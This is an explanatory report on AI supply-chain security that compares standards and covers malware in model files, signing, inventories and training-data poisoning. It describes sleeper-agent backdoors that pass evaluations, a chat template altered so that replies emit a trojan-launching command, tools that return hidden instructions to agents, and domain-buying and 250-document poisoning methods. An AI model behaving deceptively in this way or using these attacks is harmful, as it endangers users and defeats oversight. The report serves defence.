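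Attackers can also get in through the tools that people connect to agents. If the shop let its assistant use an outside parcel-tracking tool, the tool could contain malware or return hidden instructions for the assistant along with the delivery date. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that attackers had placed malware on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a site for sharing agent add-ons.

### What a file scanner can find

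A scanner can often find malicious code in a file without running it. Code that steals a password has to take steps such as opening a network connection or starting another program, and the instructions for those steps are in the file. A backdoor in a model's weights consists of differences spread over many numbers, with no such instructions to find. Detecting it by reading the file would require working out what the weights do together, which nobody can yet do fully even for a clean model.

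Scanners also miss some malicious code. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a 2025 case in which the site's scanners failed to flag two models with malicious code in their pickle files. The models appeared to be a trial run. One of the scanners, Picklescan, checks files against a list of dangerous functions. The security firm ReversingLabs, which discovered the models, points out that attackers can use functions missing from the list, and that Picklescan couldn't properly scan broken files like these. A broken file can still run malicious code, because Python executes a pickle's instructions in order and may reach the malicious ones before it reaches the broken part.

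Buyers can avoid much of this risk by refusing pickle files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends formats that can't run code and says they rarely have significant downsides. These formats don't protect against backdoors, because the weights themselves can be backdoored.

### The buyer's duties

ETSI makes the buyer responsible for much of the checking. Principle 2 of its standard requires a developer or system operator that uses an external component to assess the security risks, including those specific to AI, and to carry out due diligence in line with its existing software development process. The shop would have to do this for the downloaded model and the software that runs it. The same principle requires the shop to assess outside providers, such as its cloud company.

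Principle 7 covers the supply chain. It first requires following "secure software supply chain processes", which the standard doesn't define. A system operator may still use a model or component that isn't well documented or secured, but it must be able to justify the decision in writing, for example because there was no other supplier. It also needs a risk assessment and controls that make up for the weakness.

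The operator must then share this documentation with end-users in an accessible way. The shop's customers could read why it chose a model of uncertain origin. A shop that doesn't want to publish that explanation has a reason to pick a better model. ETSI doesn't define "well-documented", however. Companies often release models with test scores and a general description but little about the training data, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether that is enough.

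Developers and system operators shall also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. "Re-run" suggests repeating the maker's published tests, which would show whether the downloaded model performs as claimed. The provision doesn't mention backdoors. Under Principle 9, the operator shall also test the system before deployment and should use independent security testers with relevant skills.

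### Would the required checks have worked?

In May 2026 a fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security firm HiddenLayer, reports that it copied a genuine OpenAI release and had an almost identical description. The page's instructions were to run a script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer identified the malicious code on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed the model.

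The page had shown about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated both figures. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the script.

Due diligence under Principle 2 should have caught this fake. A buyer who followed the link on OpenAI's own website would have arrived at a different page. Re-running evaluations would have come too late, because anyone who loaded the model as instructed had already run the script.

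The second case involved LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions that stole passwords and keys. They had obtained a publishing key through a compromise of Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws in software. PyPI is the public index that distributes most Python packages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The first of 13 user reports arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the malware kept starting new processes until machines crashed. This mistake by the attackers helped expose the malware, which might have lasted much longer if it had been better written.

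A buyer who vetted LiteLLM would have found a genuine project with over 95 million downloads a month. A careful buyer might have noticed that the published package didn't match the project's source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* warns about this mismatch, but few buyers compare the two. A lock file would have been more practical. It records the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package, so the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest.

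PyPI also recommends waiting, for instance three days, before installing any new release. Three days would have been more than enough here, but waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and urgent security fixes need an exception. Both measures would fall under ETSI's duty to follow secure supply chain processes, but the standard mentions neither, so an organisation could have a written process that lacks both and still argue that it complies.

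In November 2026 attackers spread malware using models in GGUF, a format that is safer than pickle and commonly used to run models on one's own computer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones, all using GGUF, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title probably overstates the number of victims because it counts downloads rather than people.

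Two of the files contained a Windows trojan after the model data, where it did nothing by itself. The attacker later changed the chat template, the part of the file that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. From then on, the model began every reply with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners didn't flag the files in tests.

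Even a simple evaluation would have caught the final version, because every reply started with the same strange command. A shop that tested the earlier version but accepted the update without testing would have missed it. ETSI's requirement to re-run evaluations is therefore much more useful if it covers every update, which seems the sensible reading. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but on 29 November KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) used fingerprint matching to find one of the files still available from Ollama, another source of models.

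Other counts are far higher than five in over three million. Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined over four million by May and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, The Next Web reported. The difference is probably mostly in what each counted, since an unsafe file is not necessarily an attack. Neither figure measures how many models have backdoors in their weights.

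### Australian and industry advice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance on 16 October 2025 with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance is entirely advisory and is built around questions for buyers and their suppliers, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose main sponsors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several security vendors, according to OASIS Open, the standards organisation that hosts it. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), approved on 12 June, has tables that list each threat with its likely damage and a countermeasure.

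| Subject | ETSI | Australian Cyber Security Centre | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly documented model | Justify its use in writing, assess the risk and add controls | Choose models that list their data sources and limitations | Don't deploy a model without proper provenance records |
| Model file formats | No specific provision | Use formats that can't run code, where possible | Use only safe formats and check signatures before loading |
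| Testing | Re-run evaluations on released models | Test performance at the start and periodically | Confirm that outside applications contain no malicious code or backdoor |
| Tools a model can use | Grant only the permissions it needs, after a risk assessment | Give software the least privilege it needs | Allow only read operations, where possible |
| Outside providers | Carry out due diligence; assurance is a recommendation | Assess and monitor them; agree terms such as audit rights | Assess outside services, monitor traffic and have a fallback |

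CoSAI has the strictest rule on poorly documented models. It is easier to enforce than ETSI's because nobody has to judge whether a justification is good enough, but an organisation that applied it fully would have to give up many free models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is more open about the limits of the checks, warning that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work and that a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out changes made before publication.

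The two also differ on what a test can establish. The Australian guidance says that unexpected results "can indicate" poisoning, while CoSAI wants testing to confirm that no backdoor exists, which no available test can do for a language model.

### Can re-running evaluations find a backdoor?

The 2024 experiment "Sleeper Agents" made this problem widely known. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour in a particular context, such as when the system prompt contained a certain year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. If the shop's model had a backdoor triggered by the year 2027, it could pass every test in December 2026.

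Testers can rarely find a backdoor's trigger by guessing. If the trigger is two particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 100 million possible pairs, and trying one every second would take more than three years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared. General performance also reveals little about whether a model has a backdoor. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored models scored less than 1% below the originals on a standard benchmark.

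Re-running evaluations can still reveal a model that performs worse than its maker advertised, a tampered template like the one in November, or a backdoor whose trigger is common enough to appear in ordinary questions. Researchers have had more success detecting subtler problems by examining the model's workings.

A Microsoft scanner called "Trigger in the Haystack" tries to reconstruct the trigger that activates a model's backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the results don't show whether the scanner works on the much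 larger models that leading companies sell.

False alarms matter as much as detections to anyone who scans many models. The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 13 clean models, so the result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. If the rate were 5% and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 models would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

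*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) gives an example of how easily a detection method's false-alarm rate can change. The method compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with the changes seen in clean models. It flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, which had been trained in smaller steps than the models used to set the threshold. After the researchers corrected for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run of 50 suspects. Buyers often don't know how a supplier trained a model, and six clean models are very few for estimating a false-alarm rate.

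This method would suit the shop's own fine-tuning, because the shop has the weights from before and after. It could show whether fine-tuning on the purchased conversations had introduced a backdoor. It would probably miss a backdoor in the original download, because that would be present in both versions.

Some detection methods give only a clue to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a rebuilt sleeper-agent model with 7 billion weights, whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to guess the exact trigger.

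*SpecGuard* (2026) instead checks the model during use. Many systems save time by having a small "draft" model guess the next words, which the main model then accepts or rejects. An active backdoor makes the main model reject more guesses than usual. In the main experiments, the method missed no more than 0.3% of requests containing the backdoor's trigger. False alarms came mostly from short, harmless replies. The method can fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, so a buyer shouldn't get both models from a source it doesn't trust.

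The shop can meet ETSI's requirement by re-running evaluations, but its model may still have a backdoor. Backdoor detectors lower that risk for small models whose weights the buyer holds, but the shop needs its access limit even if it uses a detector.

### When the seller is too big to inspect

If the shop rented a model from a large AI company instead, it couldn't examine the weights or the training data. A provider with millions of customers would also have little reason to negotiate with one paying $1,000 a month. ETSI still requires due diligence but doesn't say what a buyer should do if the provider won't answer questions.

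The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests contract terms that restrict the use of the customer's data for training, grant audit rights, guarantee continuity and divide responsibilities. A bank or a government department might obtain all of these, but the shop will mostly have to choose between standard contracts. It should look for one that requires the provider to report security incidents promptly. Compensation is a poor substitute for prompt reporting. If the contract limited compensation to a year's fees, the shop would recover at most $12,000 of the $500,000 that a large leak would cost.

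Disclosure is more promising for small buyers because the provider does the work once for all its customers. ETSI requires developers to test models before releasing them and to publish fingerprints of the components they share. It only recommends that they provide their test findings and design documentation, although small buyers need these most.

An outside assessor could also check a provider on behalf of many customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* calls for yearly independent assessments, including adversarial testing. An assessor with access to the weights could run detectors that no customer can. The shop would need to read the scope of the assessment, because a review of the provider's passwords and office security wouldn't detect backdoors.

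A shop that downloads a free model holds the weights and can run any test it likes, but it usually has no contract and may have nobody to ask. If it has no specialist to run the tests, it gains little from holding the weights and may be better off renting a model from a provider that publishes its assessments.

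## What can an inventory and a digital signature prove about a model?

A buyer can't test a model for every backdoor, but it can ask for an inventory of what went into the model and a digital signature. The signature lets the buyer check who released the files and whether anyone has changed them since. Together, the two make it much quicker to find out whether a newly discovered problem affects the buyer, though neither shows that the model is harmless.

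### From software inventories to AI inventories

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and the components inside those. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026. The document sets out the minimum that an SBOM should contain. The fields for each component include its name, producer, version, licence and hash. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file's contents, that identifies the file. The 2021 edition didn't include hashes and covered only the top layer of dependencies, so an SBOM that met only that minimum would have missed most of the packages that the shop's assistant relies on.

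An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to an ordinary software inventory. CISA treats AI as software, so an AI system still needs the ordinary inventory. For the AI-specific fields, CISA points to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose list of 12 May is the latest from governments. The list has about 50 elements in seven clusters, which cover the inventory itself, the system, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The fields for a model include its producer, version, hash, licence, training methods and predecessor. Those for a dataset include its origin, collection and processing methods, hash and sensitivity.

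The group calls these "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that an optional list can hardly serve as a minimum. They also find some fields too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. For example, the shop could write "input filter" under security controls without saying whether the filter stops anything. The memo's proposal is shorter and focuses on what a producer can realistically record today, such as names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers. That seems the better starting point for a small company.

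### Two formats

Most inventories use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate profiles for AI and for datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. The AI profile has fields for a model's type, training, limitations and known safety risks, and the dataset profile includes size, collection method and known bias. SPDX also has a "trained on" relationship, which links a model to a dataset used to train it.

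CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, puts models and datasets in its general list of components. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal on GitHub for checking AI inventories automatically, maps models to the CycloneDX type "machine-learning-model" and datasets to the type "data". Training details and limitations go in a model card attached to the model's entry. The model's parent goes under "pedigree", which lists a component's ancestors.

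Either format can hold everything the shop needs. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so a buyer's tools should read both. The version matters more than the format. The ISO edition of SPDX that CISA cites dates from 2021, before the AI profiles existed, so a buyer whose contract specifies only "ISO SPDX" might receive an inventory with no fields for AI.

### An entry for the shop's model

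An invented entry for the shop's assistant, written in plain words instead of either format, might look like this. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | returns-assistant 1.2 |
| Producer | The shop |
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e…a94f |
| Parent model | Heron-8B 2.1, from the AI laboratory; hash 51d0…e3b8 |
| Change to the parent | Fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning data | Service Conversations 2025, from the data company; hash b27f…0c6d |
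| Sensitivity of that data | Contains personal data |
| Original source of the conversations | Unknown |
| Parent's training data | Unknown; the laboratory hasn't published it |

The entry should include the two unknowns. CISA asks whoever writes an inventory to mark missing information and to say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The laboratory presumably knows what it trained Heron on, so its own inventory should mark that field as withheld.

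An inventory is only a set of claims by whoever wrote it. In September 2024 a model called Reflection-70B drew attention as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, until outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. *modelDNA* (2026) recounts the case and presents a tool that automates such comparisons. It cites at least ten papers showing that a model's weights retain signs of its parent model after fine-tuning, and in some cases after deliberate disguise. A buyer can therefore test the "parent model" line of an inventory, but the line on fine-tuning data is much harder to test because the weights contain no list of that data.

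### How to sign a model

Model signing attaches a digital signature to a model's files. The main specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, comes from a group within the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works for files of any format and size:

1. The signer's software calculates the hash of every file in the release, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model.
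2. The software lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the signer holds. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key.
4. The signer publishes the signature as a separate file next to the model, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. The recipient's software checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then calculates the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

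With Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a free tool for signing models, a developer doesn't have to protect a key for years. The developer can instead log in through a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receive a short-lived certificate. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. If a thief signed a model with the laboratory's account, the laboratory could see the entry if somebody there was watching the log.

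The last step is the easiest for the recipient to get wrong. The software can't determine who should have signed a model, so the shop has to specify the expected identity. The attackers who copied OpenAI's model in May 2026 could have validly signed their fake from their own account, and a shop that accepted any valid signature would have installed it. If OpenAI had signed the original, a shop that took the expected identity from OpenAI's website would have rejected the copy. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) also leaves consumers to decide whom to trust, partly so that they can react quickly when a supplier is compromised.

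It also matters which files the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, but not templates and configuration files. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack the paper demonstrates.

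### What the check catches and what it misses

Suppose someone breaks into the download site and changes one byte of a 16-gigabyte weights file. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the check fails. If the attacker changes the manifest to match, the signature on the manifest is no longer valid. If the attacker then signs the new manifest, the signer's identity is not the laboratory's. To pass all three checks, the attacker would need the laboratory's key or account.

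ETSI asks for less than this. It requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can verify that the components are authentic. The laboratory has to do this for Heron, but the shop doesn't have to for a model that stays on its own server. A hash reveals the changed byte if the recipient gets it from a safe place, but an attacker who controls a page with both the download and the hash can replace both. ETSI doesn't require a signature, and it doesn't explicitly tell recipients to compare the hashes, though its requirement for tools to "authenticate" assets presumably covers that. The shop should look for a signature as well, or at least get the hash from the laboratory's own website.

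If the laboratory itself, or one of its employees, puts a backdoor in the model before signing it, every check still passes. The hashes match and the identity is right, because the signature shows only that these are the files the laboratory released. To look for backdoors, a buyer still needs the detection methods, with their limits. The signature becomes useful once someone has discovered the backdoor, because it ties the model to the laboratory, which will find it hard to blame a tampered download, and tells buyers whose other models to examine.

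Fine-tuning is also a legitimate change, but it alters the weights, so the shop's model fails the check against the laboratory's manifest. That is the correct result, because the laboratory never made or tested that version. The shop needs to check the laboratory's signature before training, sign the result itself, and record the parent model's name and hash in its inventory. Without that record, someone who later learned of a flaw in the parent model, Heron, could not easily tell that the shop's returns-assistant was affected.

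Compressed copies have the same problem on a larger scale. Many people run a version of a model that stores each weight in less space, because the original is too big for their computers. Usually an outsider makes this version, so the laboratory's signature doesn't cover it. The outsider can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest outsider can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored copy.

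As a remedy, Liu and Tsai investigate repeating the compression and checking whether the result is identical. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files in August 2026 and could assess 198. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 of these, but none recorded enough about how the publisher had made the copy for an outsider to repeat the process reliably. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, the published description was enough to recreate only one. After adding two missing details about the settings, they recreated seven, bit for bit, on a common type of processor. Publishers could therefore make many more copies reproducible by adding a few lines of documentation. Even an exact match would only rule out tampering during compression, since a backdoor in the original weights can survive faithful compression.

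### A record of how the file was made

Build provenance is a record of the inputs and process that produced a file, usually signed by the service that built it. It partly connects the inventory of a model's components to the signed file. The best-known framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first level requires only that a record exist. The second requires the build service to sign the record, and the third also requires the service to keep its signing key inaccessible to the code it runs. Sigstore has a separate project that produces SLSA records for models.

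For the shop's model, the record would list the hash of the new weights, the version of the training script, and the hashes of Heron and the purchased conversations. If an employee swapped the weights after training, the hash of the swapped file wouldn't match the record. The record would still be valid if the conversations were poisoned, because the shop did train on them, but it would identify the dataset, so the shop would know which model to withdraw.

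Provenance might have helped with LiteLLM, the Python package whose publishing key attackers had stolen. They could upload bad versions, but the key alone wouldn't have let them obtain a record showing that the project's own build service had made those versions. Provenance would have protected only users who required such a record, and only if the project had been providing one.

SLSA's draft *dependency provenance* extends the idea to components that an organisation brings in from outside. The record links a security scan's result to the scanned file's hash and the time of the scan. The shop could later use this record to show which copy of Heron it had scanned, and that it hadn't relied on an old result for a newer file.

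### How many models have these records?

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on public sites. Liu and Tsai say NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes signing a whole release as rare on open model sites.

Better figures exist for documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic inventory generator on every Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests how often a model's written description names the right parent model, and *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveys people who publish or use models.

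| Source | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, July 2026 | Licence listed for 73%, datasets for 39%; on average 20% of the score for model-card fields |
| Horwitz and colleagues, cited in *modelDNA* | Models on Hugging Face, cited July 2026 | Over 60% have no documented parent |
| *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* | 2,055 derived models, November 2026 | Description names the correct parent for 54% |
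| *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* | Survey, July 2026 | 28% of publishers and 31% of users had been able to trace a model's parentage |
| Liu and Tsai | 198 popular repositories of compressed models, August 2026 | None record the full build details |

The inventories that Erfan and colleagues generated from public pages scored 54 out of 100 on average, and none scored above 69. These scores overstate how well the models are documented, because every inventory received the full 20 points for basic structure, such as a serial number that the generator supplies automatically. Because the researchers made the inventories themselves, the scores show what an inventory could contain, not how many publishers provide one.

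The figures on parents could be too high or too low. Some of the models without a documented parent probably have none, because their makers trained them from scratch. The 54% is a low estimate of what a user could find, because the benchmark had removed the separate field where publishers can name a parent. But that field is optional, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it. All these figures come from Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence about the records that companies keep privately or give to large customers.

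### Should buyers require an inventory?

The best reason to require an inventory is that it helps a company respond quickly when somebody announces a flaw. Without one, a company with 50 AI systems has to ask 50 teams whether they use the faulty component, and some of them won't know. With up-to-date inventories, it can search for the component's name and version in minutes. When attackers published the malicious versions of LiteLLM, such a search would have shown which systems had installed them and whose passwords needed replacing. It wouldn't have stopped the theft, because the malware had already run.

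The search is equally valuable for models, which spread through their descendants. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) studied 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found references to them in 5,040 code repositories. Only 136 of the models had served as parents, but these had 419 known descendants. The real number is probably higher, because many models have no documented parent.

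CISA also wants a company that receives an inventory to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect it if the flawed component isn't listed. That conclusion is safe only when the list is complete. The G7 group adds that an inventory alone is not enough and recommends connecting it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities and follow security bulletins.

Inventories go out of date, so CISA recommends a new one for every version, which is reasonable if software produces it automatically during each build. CISA concedes that some cloud services can change so often that a constant stream of inventories would overwhelm both suppliers and customers, and suggests that customers could instead fetch a snapshot when they need one. Agents that pick up new tools while running are even harder to inventory. Friedman and Leiserson accept that no inventory can fully capture such a system at a given moment.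 The shop would need a list of what it had installed and also logs of which tools its assistant had used.

Companies also object that an inventory would expose trade secrets. Many of the largest commercial developers keep their training data confidential, so the most widely used models will often have the least complete entries. Friedman and Leiserson reply that the inventory should record the gap as a "known unknown", which may gradually change what buyers expect. They also suggest requiring producers to keep the records and answer specific questions without handing over the whole list. A US law from December 2022 similarly requires government contractors to certify that they don't use components from three named Chinese companies. A model's maker could confirm whether it had trained on a particular poisoned dataset without disclosing the rest of its training data. The customer would have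 to trust the answer, although a false one could breach the contract.

Sometimes the maker doesn't know where the training data came from either. A dataset may combine older datasets whose sources nobody wrote down, and a company that downloads it can't reconstruct them. Requiring an inventory won't recover that information, and a buyer can't search an entry marked "unknown" for a poisoned source. This is a good reason to begin with fields that producers can fill in reliably, such as software versions, hashes and parent models, and to treat complete training data records as a longer-term aim. The shop would then refuse a model with no named producer or hash but accept, for now, one whose training data is only partly known.

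## How do the standards deal with poisoned or untraceable training data?

An organization that accepts a model without knowing all of its training data also accepts the risk that someone poisoned the unknown part. Security standards do fairly little to detect poisoned data, but they can help a developer trace it once someone has reported it.

### Why datasets are harder to secure than software

Large datasets lack two advantages of software packages, which usually come in numbered versions that don't change and contain code that a determined buyer could read. LAION-400M, a well-known dataset for training image models, lists about 400 million captioned pictures, too many for anyone to inspect in full.

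Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses, because the pictures take up too much storage or belong to other people. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, whose owners may have changed them since the list was made. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, compared LAION-400M as released in November 2021 with their own later downloads. By August 2022, 183 million pictures had changed, and three-quarters of the websites had at least one changed picture. None of the websites they checked looked malicious. Still, two people who download the same dataset at different times may train on quite different pictures.

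Many people also handle the data before training. Curators build small datasets out of larger ones, contractors write and label examples, and sellers combine collections from several sources. Someone at any of these stages can add harmful examples, which may look like ordinary text. Training then mixes everything into the weights, so the shop can't remove one conversation from a trained model the way it can replace a bad software package.

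### Expired websites

Carlini and colleagues also showed how an outsider could poison an existing dataset. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The dataset still lists those addresses, so later users download the attacker's pictures and pair them with the original captions. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

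This attack works only if people still download the old lists, so the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, 1,000 altered pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

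The second attack used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many datasets come from snapshots of the site. An attacker could predict to the minute when Wikipedia would copy a given article, and an edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even after volunteers corrected the live page.

The researchers looked for signs of real domain-buying attacks in two datasets and found none. Their main remedy was for curators to publish a hash of every file, so that download software could reject any file that had changed. The curators of six of the ten datasets adopted it. However, the software would also reject a picture that its owner had only resized. A strict check in August 2022 would have rejected at least 183 million pictures, almost half of LAION-400M.

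### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because few attackers could plant enough text to make up 0.1% of a huge dataset. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage matters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

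The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so the largest models learned from 260 billion tokens. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models for each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

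Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To measure this, the team gave each model 300 openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the text it wrote. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text.

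The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was no better protected than the smallest, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The result was similar for fine-tuning, which matters more to the shop. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. The backdoored models still refused when the trigger was missing, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

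The experiment doesn't show that anyone with 250 web pages can take over a commercial model. Anthropic says the result applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and a more complicated behaviour, such as approving a refund through a software tool, may need more examples. The team didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant, and earlier studies of this are inconclusive. The team also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's filters. A filter for garbled text might well have removed these documents.

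Even so, the result is a problem for any rule that tolerates a small percentage of bad data, because 250 documents will be below almost any percentage limit in a large enough dataset.

### ETSI's records

ETSI's Principle 8, on documentation, requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI requires this because it expects poisoned data to be discovered after training, "if at all".

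The documentation "should include at a minimum" the source, such as the address of the web page, and the date and time of collection. The word "should" makes these details optional. A developer could therefore write only "public web pages, collected by our own crawler" and argue that it had met the requirement, although this note would be almost useless after an attack.

The rule also leaves out data that isn't public, such as the conversations the shop bought, so the shop has to rely on more general provisions for those. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail for their datasets and to assess outside components, but only recommends that they list the sources of fine-tuning data. It also requires checks and "sanitisation" of data, repeated when developers revise a model in response to user feedback. It doesn't specify which checks, and the duty depends on how much access the organisation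 has. The shop has never seen the training data of its parent model, Heron, so it can do little to check or sanitise that data.

### The American and allied guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on protecting AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The advice is more detailed than Principle 8, but none of it is mandatory.

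The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises organisations to sign their original data, have each person who changes it sign the new version, and keep the history in a ledger that accepts additions but no alterations. It also advises them to check the database's certificate before every training run and stop the run if the check fails. Signing would not protect the shop if its conversations were already poisoned when it bought them, because signatures only reveal changes made after the data was signed.

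The advice on outside data varies with its source. Curators of link lists should publish hashes of the linked content, and sites like Wikipedia should copy their pages in random order or hold back edits for review before releasing a snapshot. Web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. The NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, which would make poisoning more difficult but would discard most original writing. It recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not use it for now.

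That would rule out web crawls for the shop, but Heron was probably trained on one. Buyers of finished models should get assurances from the developer that the training data contained nothing *known* to be compromised. A developer that had never checked for poison could honestly give that assurance, so the shop should also ask how the developer checked. The NSA calls filtering malicious data "a best-effort endeavor" and says it can't yet prescribe precise methods.

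Later research casts doubt on one NSA recommendation. When there are few poisoned examples, the NSA advises adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that mixing in far more clean data barely helped, even with only a few hundred poisoned documents. However, a backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone, so the advice may have some value if the clean data comes last.

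The guidance also suggests how to distinguish poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in what users send to a system. Slow changes in performance point to drift, while sudden changes point to an attack. But a backdoor may not affect performance until somebody uses its trigger.

### The Chinese standards on data and labelling

China issued three recommended national standards on this subject in April 2025, and they took effect that November. The most relevant is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

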